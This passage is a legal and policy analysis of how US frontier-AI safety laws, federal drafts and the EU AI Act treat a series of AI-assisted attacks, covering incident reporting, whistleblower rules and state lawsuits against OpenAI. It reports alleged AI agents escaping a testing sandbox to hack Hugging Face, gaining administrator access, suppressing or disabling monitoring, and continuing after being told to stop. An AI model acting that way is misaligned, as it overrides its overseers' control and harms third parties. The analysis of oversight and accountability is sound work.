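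Government institutes have also concentrated on other areas. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards and human influence as the main subjects of the institute's public testing. The institute also commissioned a randomised trial on hacking with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. That trial is relevant to a different part of the statutory list.

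The Amazon study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the statutory question, though it also leaves out conventional weapons. In it, 527 people with little technical training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. The aim was at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, which concerned smuggling. Some participants had only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model.

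The design separates help with a new plan from help with improving an existing one. This distinction is useful for applying the public-information exclusion, because correcting someone's mistakes is the help a website is least likely to provide. The two effects sometimes differed, and in at least one area they went in opposite directions.

Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and Amazon says the uplift disappeared after the company changed the model and its safeguards. Yet the experts rated the model's instructions expert-level in all four areas, in 19% to 69% of cases. A model can therefore give "expert-level assistance" without making much difference to the result, so an assessor needs separate evidence for the listed conduct and for the model's contribution. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the success rates are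 experts' guesses.

Its definition of material uplift was designed to ignore small effects on one person, so it would also miss the uplift spread over the 300 attempts. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scale, which means ten percentage points for a success rate. A rise from 10% to 15% is half that, but it produces 15 more successful attacks over 300 attempts.

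A randomised trial shows how an assessor could make the comparison by having people carry out tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The researchers blocked AI models for the internet-only group, which matches the statutory baseline. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

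The models may still have helped despite that result. The researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. That range includes a moderate reduction, no effect and a more than twofold increase. It also includes the 1.5-fold increase in the 300 attempts, so a trial of this size could easily miss an effect that matters across many attacks. The figures cannot be applied to bombings or drones, since the tasks were biological and the models date from mid-2025.

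A trial would need almost 1,400 participants, about nine times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the usual significance level. Researchers could not ask participants to build weapons, so they would have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as assembling ordinary electronics or planning drone deliveries. The assessor would then have to judge how well success at those tasks predicts success in an attack.

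## Duties and legal claims that apply below the threshold

A developer whose model helped with a series of small attacks may have to report one of them even if the series falls short of the threshold. The reporting duty covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Only one requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and for two others a single injury is enough. Both laws also leave other legal claims in place, so a state or a victim can still sue a developer even if it had no incident to report.

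### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The short names in this table are not statutory terms. The conditions come from AGORA's copy of SB 53, and the amended RAISE Act has the same four kinds.

| Kind | What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authority | One death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 casualties, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
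| Loss of control | A frontier model gets out of control | One death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception | None, but the episode must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

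The 40 unconnected plotters caused 120 casualties, but they used the chatbot in the ordinary way. Nobody stole its weights, it followed its users' instructions and it did not deceive its developer. The only remaining kind of reportable incident involves catastrophic risk, and the attacks don't qualify because none had more than three casualties. If a 41st plotter followed advice from a stolen copy of the same model and left one passer-by with a cut hand, the developer would have to report that attack, but not the other 40. The cut would be enough because the laws require only "bodily injury" for incidents involving stolen weights, not "serious" injury.

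The developer might answer that the injury did not result from the theft. For stolen weights, the harm must be one that the unauthorised access "results in". The US Supreme Court read similar wording strictly in *Burrage*. If the public chatbot would have given the 41st plotter the same advice, the theft arguably made no difference, but that argument is much weaker if the plotter needed the stolen copy because the public version refused to help.

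Neither law defines "loss of control". A user who tricks a chatbot into answering has probably not caused a loss of control, for the reasons given earlier, but an agent that carries on after its user tells it to stop has clearly escaped that user's control. If the user in the drone run called off the attack after the third site and the agent went on to a fourth, one injury there would be enough, which could make the dispute about counting sites irrelevant.

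OpenAI's models also got out of control when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody is known to have been hurt. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason the company had no duty to report the hack, which is that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation it was running, but this overstates the exclusion. The exclusion applies only to reportable incidents involving deception, and only when they happen in tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. If an agent in a hacking test shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died, the developer would have to report it.

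OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If none of those events injured anyone, none was reportable as a loss of control, regardless of how many there were.

Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that can be reportable before any harm has happened. If the chatbot had hidden a plotter's questions about a toxic agent from the developer's monitoring, the developer might have to report that even if the plotter never acted. But the episode must show a materially higher *catastrophic* risk, so the definition of catastrophic risk still matters, applied to harm that could happen. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according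 to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether that was a critical safety incident depends on whether the agents had actually deceived anyone and on what they could have done unwatched.

The next table applies the four kinds to the invented cases, still assuming that what each model did is on the statutory list.

| Case | Reportable as described? | A change that would alter the answer |
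|---|---|---|
| The unconnected plotters | No | One plotter uses a stolen copy of the model and injures one person |
| The bombing cell | Probably not | The cell's AI agent carries on after its members tell it to stop, and injures one person |
| The drone run | Probably, if the 10 sites are one incident | A court counts 10 incidents and the agent obeyed its user throughout |
| The assembled plot | Yes, for each developer that materially contributed | Ten of the injuries turn out not to be serious, which leaves exactly 50 casualties |

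### Deadlines and who can report

Developers ordinarily have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. If the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", both laws also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer should still file the ordinary report, because neither law clearly makes the urgent notice a substitute for it.

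The 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident already exists, and a chat in which someone describes a bombing planned for the next day is not one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* interprets the rule in much the same way, arguing that some harm will usually need to have occurred already, with more imminent, and that deception is the only exception.

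The rule could still matter for a series of attacks. Suppose the bombing cell was running a stolen copy of a model and its first bomb injured one person. If the developer discovered this while the bombers were still at large, it would have 24 hours to tell the police. The later bombings would probably be part of the same critical safety incident, since the statutory event is the unauthorised access and the injuries are its results. Both laws would allow the developer to add them in an amended report.

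A member of the public can report a critical safety incident in either state, but must explain why it qualifies. A survivor of one of the plotters' attacks would rarely know what the chatbot had said, let alone whether someone had stolen its weights. New York's office must consider passing developers' reports to the state attorney general, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other state agencies or the federal government.

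Each state will also produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. California's summary would not include attacks like the plotters', because developers had no duty to report them. New York's may include anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could mention a series of such attacks. The office may also impose further reporting requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and could use that power to ask about smaller attacks.

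### What protection an employee has

Someone at the developer may be the first to notice that many attackers are using the same chatbot. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, now including SB 53, to a government agency. SB 53 also protects "covered employees", whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report a danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

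In the plotters' case, the words "single incident" again limit the added protection for employees. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of deaths "through separate channels and at different times" without creating a catastrophic risk that an employee can report. An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so a mistaken but sensible reading of the definition might be enough. The employee would be safer if the report also cited another ground, such as the chance of one much larger attack or a misleading statement by the developer about how it manages catastrophic risk.

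It is also unclear whom the whistleblower rules protect. They have their own, wider definition of critical safety incident, which includes theft of model weights that leads only to property damage. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading could therefore cover anyone who works on information security. The rules generally do not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models.

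Large developers must let covered employees raise these concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and inform directors every quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel but must meet the stricter "reasonable cause" test to be protected from retaliation. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is a small amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because the employee can ask for damages, legal fees and an urgent court order.

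Morrison Foerster notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. But New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of significant danger to even one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Someone who reported the plotters' chats might therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

### Claims outside the two laws

The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights. The RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue for breaches of the Act, so a victim could not sue over a missing incident report but could still sue for negligence. The rules for a series of attacks differ greatly among the main legal claims.

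| Claim | Who can bring it | Minimum harm | How it treats a series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition (California) | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; private people who lost money or property | None for the attorney general | Each violation can add a penalty |
| Public nuisance | Mainly states and local governments | Harm to a community or a considerable number of people | One continuing condition |
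| Negligence or defective product | Those who suffered the loss | One person's loss | Each claimant proves their own case |
| Aiding and abetting | Those who suffered the loss | One person's loss | The claimant must link the help to a particular wrong |

Lawsuits may not make models much safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers lack the data to price most of these risks or to demand useful safeguards, and that victims may never learn what part AI played. For these reasons, they approve of SB 53's focus on reporting. The law's $1 million maximum penalty applies to breaches of duties under SB 53, such as failing to report, and does not limit what a victim can recover in another claim, although their post describes it as a limit on penalties for major incidents.

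### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that about 700 experimental agents escaped a testing environment in July and attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

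Bonta called the hack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That number comes from OpenAI's disclosures to his office and counts losses of control during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, so the state may still be right that it does not know the full extent of the problem.

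California alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. Its unfair competition claim is that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation. It also seeks an order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

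Press accounts of the 31-page complaint do not mention a claim under SB 53, but the complaint may still rely on it. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices and lets the state base a claim on a breach of another statute, so the unfair competition claim could include a breach of SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Citing the case as the first use of SB 53 in court would require checking the complaint for this.

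OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. According to the Associated Press, he said that since the hack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

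Under the unfair competition law, a court can add up penalties for many small events without treating them as one incident. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum penalty would be only $200,000 for each defendant. But misleading statements can count separately, and a company may make many of them. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations of this law and a related one on advertising. The state did not have to show that any single violation caused a disaster.

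In the plotters' case, the state would have to show that the developer engaged in an unfair, unlawful or deceptive practice, such as falsely claiming that its chatbot refused to help with attacks. The number of violations would then depend on how often the developer made the claim, not on the 120 casualties.

### How a public nuisance can cover many events

Under California's Civil Code, a public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, even if it hurts some more than others. The nuisance is a harmful condition, which may consist of many separate events. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court upheld an order against gang members who had taken over a four-block neighbourhood in San Jose. Drug dealing, vandalism and gunfire by different people on different days together made up the nuisance.

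California courts have also applied the idea to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint inside older homes across ten cities and counties, because they had promoted it for that use while knowing the danger. The companies objected that the paint was in private houses, but the court treated housing as a community resource and the paint as a public problem.

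A state could describe the plotters' case in the same way. The condition would be a publicly available chatbot that helps people plan attacks. The 40 attacks would be evidence of how dangerous the chatbot was, and the court would not have to decide whether they were a single incident. If the state won, the court could order the developer to fix the chatbot, which is a more direct remedy than a penalty for an unfiled report.

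The state would still have a hard case, because it must show that the interference with the public was substantial and unreasonable, which means weighing the harm against the chatbot's usefulness to millions of other people. The developer would argue that 40 attacks in 40 towns do not affect any one community. The bombing cell would make a stronger case, since three weeks of bombs in one city would frighten everyone who lived there, but the developer would blame the bombers.

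Other states' courts have been wary of using nuisance law against makers of lawful products. In 2003 a New York appeal court dismissed the state's nuisance suit against gun manufacturers, partly because criminals' acts came between the sales and the shootings. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that the company did not control the drugs after selling them. The Oklahoma court's objection is weaker for a chatbot, because the developer still runs it and can change it for every user at once. The New York court's objection about criminals' acts applies fully to the plotters and the cell.

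It does not apply to the Hugging Face hack, because no outsider directed OpenAI's agents. A win for California would therefore be a closer precedent for the drone run than for attacks in which people used a chatbot for advice.

### Florida and the other states

Florida's lawsuit is closer to the plotters' case because it concerns what users did with ChatGPT. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

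The complaint combines different kinds of harm. It cites a 16-year-old's death by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the alleged use of the chatbot by the man accused of the Florida State University shooting. SB 53 would not add those two events together, but a nuisance claim can present both as effects of one unsafe product. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls this an unusual approach that could set a precedent. The allegations are still unproven, and the Florida Attorney General's Office makes all of them "upon information and belief", except those about the defendants' public statements.

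OpenAI responded that it keeps updating ChatGPT's training to help it recognise acute distress, calm dangerous conversations and direct people to real-world help, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). By November at least eight states were suing the company over harm from its chatbot, the Associated Press reports. Their suits include claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt or kill themselves or others. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

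### Tumbler Ridge and what the developer knew

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and brother, at home, and five children and a teacher at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it saw no evidence of an imminent attack, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. The company has since said it would have reported the account under guidelines it adopted later. Altman apologised publicly in April.

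Neither AI law would have required that report. SB 53 was not yet in force in June 2025, and the chats alone were not a critical safety incident. The death toll of the later shooting was far below the threshold, even counting the attacker, though it leaves out survivors with serious injuries.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in the federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province alleges negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It seeks compensation, including the cost of a new school, and says one call to the police could have prevented the attack. Victims' families have also sued in California, alleging that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", and that it tells banned users how to resume using the service. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss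 the families' suits, arguing that British Columbia's courts should hear them.

The negligence claim depends on whether OpenAI had a duty to act on what it saw. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court limited this duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), where a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. It held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood because nobody could identify the victim in advance.

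A court may decline to extend *Tarasoff* to a chatbot's developer, which is not a therapist. If a court does extend the rule, the content of the chats will matter a great deal. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to disclose the chats, so the public cannot tell whether Van Rootselaar named a person or the school.

The aiding-and-abetting claim looks harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for letting the group use their services. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had not knowingly given substantial help to the attack. That case concerned a federal terrorism statute, but the court drew on ordinary principles of accomplice liability. British Columbia can reply that a chatbot answers each user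 individually and that OpenAI's staff had singled out this account. The province would still have to show that ChatGPT's answers helped with the shooting, and OpenAI's failure to call the police does not prove that.

A private claim can be much smaller than any of these. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a woman sued OpenAI in California in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped her former boyfriend write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Each of the plotters' 120 victims, or their families, could also sue over their own loss without reaching a threshold. A court could hear the cases together, but each claimant would have to prove that the chatbot's help had contributed to the particular attack behind their claim.

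The other 39 attacks could still help a claimant, because lawyers often use earlier, similar incidents to show that a company knew of a danger. If the developer had already banned five of the plotters for violent chats, or had learned of ten earlier attacks, victims of the eleventh could argue that it should have acted by then. That argument gets stronger with each later attack, even though the court never adds the casualties together.

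## Wording that would count a series of attacks together

A legislature that wanted the 12 bombings or the 40 unconnected attacks to count could say so in a few words. It would first have to choose a unit of counting, and each choice covers different attacks and requires different work from developers.

A legislature would also have to decide whether to add the wording to the definition of catastrophic risk or only to the reporting duty. Widening the definition would change what developers must plan for as well as what they must report.

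### Four wordings

| Unit of counting | Sample words |
|---|---|
| Single incident (current law) | "arising from a single incident" |
| Related incidents | "arising from a single incident or multiple related incidents" |
| Yearly total | "arising from one or more incidents within any 12 consecutive months" |
| No casualty threshold | "the death of, or serious injury to, any person" |

The related-incidents wording comes from the early drafts of SB 1047, which left "related" undefined. A new law should define it. Otherwise, a lawyer for the plotters' victims would argue that 40 attacks are related because all the attackers used one chatbot. The law could treat incidents as related if "the same person or group directed them under a common plan, or a frontier model carried them out under the same instruction". This definition would cover the bombing cell but not the plotters. It would also cover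 the drone run, even if the agent took three weeks to complete it.

This wording also leaves out a faulty update that sends one model's agents against 40 sites, because nobody made a plan or gave an instruction. Adding "or they resulted from the same malfunction" would cover that case. But the plotters' lawyer could then argue that a safeguard that failed in the same way 40 times was one malfunction, so the drafter would have to limit the addition to attacks in which no person chose the target.

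A yearly total ignores any link between the attacks, so it can cover the plotters. Its details matter a good deal:

- The period should be any 12 months in a row. If the law used calendar years, 30 casualties in December and 30 in January would never add up to 60.
- The count should include all of a developer's frontier models. Otherwise a company that replaced its model every four months would keep starting again from zero.
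- The developer would still have to contribute materially to each attack that counts. The plotters caused three casualties each, so the chatbot must have made a material contribution to at least 17 of the 40 attacks, which gives 51.

A yearly total would also delay reporting. If the plotters attacked at even intervals over a year, the 17th attack would come in the sixth month, and the developer would not have to report the 16 before it.

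Removing the casualty threshold from the definition of catastrophic risk would make little sense, because a framework for catastrophes would then have to cover any risk of a single death. A drafter could instead add a fifth kind of critical safety incident, such as "conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk that materially contributes to the death of, or serious injury to, any person". California and New York already have a similar rule for stolen weights and loss of control, where one injury is enough.

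The table applies the four wordings, using the definition of "related" suggested above. It again assumes that what each model did is conduct the law lists and that, unless noted, the model contributed materially.

| Wording | Unconnected plotters | Bombing cell | Drone run | Assembled plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single incident | No (3 casualties at most) | Probably not (14 at most) | Probably (75) | Yes (60) |
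| Related incidents | No (3 at most) | Yes (90) | Yes (75) | Yes (60) |
| Yearly total | Yes, if the chatbot contributed materially to 17 or more attacks | Yes (90) | Yes (75) | Yes (60) |
| No casualty threshold | 40 reportable attacks | 12 reportable attacks | 1 to 10 reportable attacks | 1 attack, which three developers must report |

None of these wordings would cover a conventional bombing planned with a chatbot's advice, because the list of conduct would still exclude it. A legislature that wanted to cover such attacks would also have to add explosives and armed drones to the list's weapons item. For the attacks that have happened so far, the list matters more than how casualties are counted. The attacks in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and at Florida State University happened within five months, but even a yearly total of their casualties would be far below the required 51.

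### Illinois kept the single incident

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Mondaq. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The version the state Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes both "more than 50 people" and "a single incident", so the four cases should have the same results under the Illinois law.

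The Senate's version leaves out California's rule that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage or loss. This would make the $1 billion threshold easier to reach after, for example, a cyberattack on a listed company.

Illinois also has an official way to reconsider the wording. From 2029, its emergency management agency must report each year to the legislature and the governor, and the report can include "recommended updates to this Act" on any part of it. California has an annual review too, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) described as recommending "appropriate updates to the law", but it covers only the definitions of which models and developers are regulated, so it can't be used to recommend changing the single-incident limit.

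### The federal draft that dropped it

Congress briefly had a draft without the "single incident" limit. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broad AI bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It kept the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but required only that the harm come "as a result of" a frontier model engaging in listed conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the state laws, lists the missing "single incident" wording among the few notable differences in the definitions.

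On its face, the draft would have let an assessor add up all 120 of the plotters' casualties. But it also dropped "materially contribute", and "as a result of" probably sets the stricter but-for test, like "results from" in *Burrage*. If only a third of the plotters' attacks could not have happened without the chatbot, about 40 casualties would count, too few to meet the threshold. The bombing cell would meet it only if the chatbot's help was necessary for at least 51 of its 90 casualties. Both changes may have been unintended, since the draft's definition was shorter than the states' in several other ways.

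Its reporting duty was much broader. A critical safety incident included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", whether or not anyone was injured. Read literally, that covers every time a user gets a chatbot to answer a question it should have refused.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The rules for frontier developers went into another bill, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restored "materially contribute" and "arising from a single incident". The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If Congress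 doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act's definition would give much the same casualty results for the four cases as the state laws. But the bill's reporting duty is wider than theirs, because a theft of weights or a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. The duty would cover losses of control like the 80 or more that OpenAI disclosed to California, but not the plotters' case, because their chatbot obeyed them. A Commerce Department official could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not change the casualty figure or the words "single incident".

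### A law without a casualty threshold

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets no numerical threshold for harm. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which it defines by the models' reach and by foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A model that gives very many people a little help fits that wording better than the phrase "a single incident".

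The same providers must report any serious incident, meaning an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, including the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 sets a reporting deadline of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

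Each of the plotters' 40 attacks could therefore be reportable in Europe. An ordinary bombing could be too, because the definition has no list of weapons and applies whether or not a human was supervising. A provider would reply that a chatbot which answers a question hasn't malfunctioned, and that the incident is attributable to the bomber, not the chatbot. The Act doesn't specify how much help amounts to leading "indirectly" to a death. An assessor in Europe wouldn't have to decide whether to count the attacks together, but would face the harder question of whether the chatbot's help led to the deaths.

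### Arguments for and against adding attacks together

Public debate has mostly been about how high the threshold should be, and hardly about whether to add attacks together. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stronger regulation want SB 53 to require reports on more incidents, such as the recent hacks. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, point out that even SB 1047 would have made developers liable only for mass casualties or enormous losses, which is less liability than other industries face. Industry groups have objected to strict rules in general. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in March 2026 that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's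 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The simplest reason to count a series of attacks together is that the victims are hurt just as badly. The plotters' separate attacks caused twice as many casualties as the assembled plot, and it seems arbitrary that only the smaller total counts. Opponents can answer that a single disaster is worse in ways the casualty total doesn't measure, because it can overwhelm hospitals and gives nobody a chance to intervene partway through. After the first few attacks in a series, the police can warn the public and the developer can block the requests involved.

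That answer assumes that someone notices the series. Forty police forces in 40 towns would each have one case with three casualties. The developer may be the only one able to see that all the attackers used the same chatbot and perhaps asked for the same help. SB 53's findings, in the copy held by AGORA, say that reporting should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", which describes a series at least as well as a single catastrophe. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy and says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents (Ziosi, 2026). Without reports on small attacks, the state would have little evidence for deciding whether they matter.

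A developer sees less than this argument implies. It has the chats but doesn't automatically learn of the attacks, and it doesn't have the chats either if people run a downloaded copy of the model on their own computers. Even so, it will often hear of an attack when the police ask for a suspect's chat logs, and no one else gets those requests from all 40 towns.

The most serious objection to adding up casualties across attacks is that any product with enough users will eventually exceed the threshold. Terrorists also use phones, maps and rental vans, which aren't considered catastrophic risks. The earlier example of 300 attempts shows how much the total depends on the period counted. In that example, 15% of attempts succeeded and each success caused four casualties, for a total of 180 if the model contributed materially to all of the attacks.

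| Attempts per year | Casualties per year | Time to reach 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.6 | Nearly 8 years |
| 85 | 51 | 1 year |
| 300 | 180 | Between 3 and 4 months |

Without a time limit, even 11 attempts a year would eventually reach the threshold. A 12-month limit would require about 85 attempts within that period. The known AI-assisted plots fall far short of that, so a yearly total would not cover every popular product today. The comparison with phones and vans is also weaker for conduct on the statutory list, because phones and vans don't provide expert-level help with a nerve agent. The comparison would be much stronger if a legislature added conventional explosives to the list and kept the total.

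Attribution gets harder as the number of attacks grows. After a single large attack, investigators can spend months on one set of chat logs. For a yearly total, someone has to decide whether the chatbot's help was material in each of 40 attacks, and a few mistakes could move the casualty total across the threshold of 50. Supporters of a yearly total could borrow an approach from drug safety. American drug companies must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, whether or not they think the drug was responsible, and the regulator then looks for patterns across many reports. A rule for AI could similarly depend on whether the attacker used the model and leave causation until later. That works for a duty to report, but a penalty for failing to plan for a risk needs stronger evidence of causation.

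Removing the threshold could also produce too many reports if the law required no harm at all. Under the June draft in Congress, developers would have to report every failed safeguard, and the few useful reports would be hard to find among a huge number of trivial ones. If the duty required both a death or serious injury and listed conduct, the plotters' attacks would lead to 40 reports in a year, which one official could read. The 2025 report by California's expert group on frontier AI recommended an incident system similar to those in aviation and healthcare, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Those industries handle far more than 40 reports a year.

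Developers could also reasonably object that they wouldn't know in advance whether a threshold based on a yearly total applied to them. Suppose attacks are independent and each causes four casualties, so it takes 13 in a year to pass 50. A developer that expects six attacks has a chance of less than 1% of reaching 13, while one that expects 12 has a chance of about 42%. An estimate wrong by a factor of two could therefore change the answer, and nobody can forecast attacks that well. Supporters can fairly reply that the single-incident wording has a similar problem, because the chance of one very large attack also depends on how many people try. But a developer can at least test whether a model is capable of helping with one very large attack, whereas it can't test how many people will misuse the model next year.

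The arguments for counting related incidents together in the definition of catastrophic risk are stronger than those against. The change would cover the bombing cell and resolve most of the dispute over the drone run, without making a popular product a catastrophic risk merely because it has many users. Using a yearly total in the definition is harder to defend. The plotters' attacks are a good reason to require reports, since a report doesn't depend on a forecast.

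### California's November recommendations

California is already considering changes to incident reporting. CalMatters reports that on 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, including how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency. Newsom presented the report on 18 November.

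According to CalMatters, the report recommends that developers report more kinds of safety incidents, and critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. It also proposes licensing auditors and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

Neither CalMatters nor Anadolu mentions a proposal to change the 50-person threshold or the words "single incident", and the governor's announcement, as printed by Random Lengths News, says only "Expand safety incident reporting". A drafter would need to check the report itself to know whether it deliberately keeps the definition. The order's emphasis on loss of control suggests that the changes would mostly affect cases like the Hugging Face hack. They would help with the drone run if the agent had disobeyed its user, but not with a chatbot that gave each of the plotters what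 they asked for.

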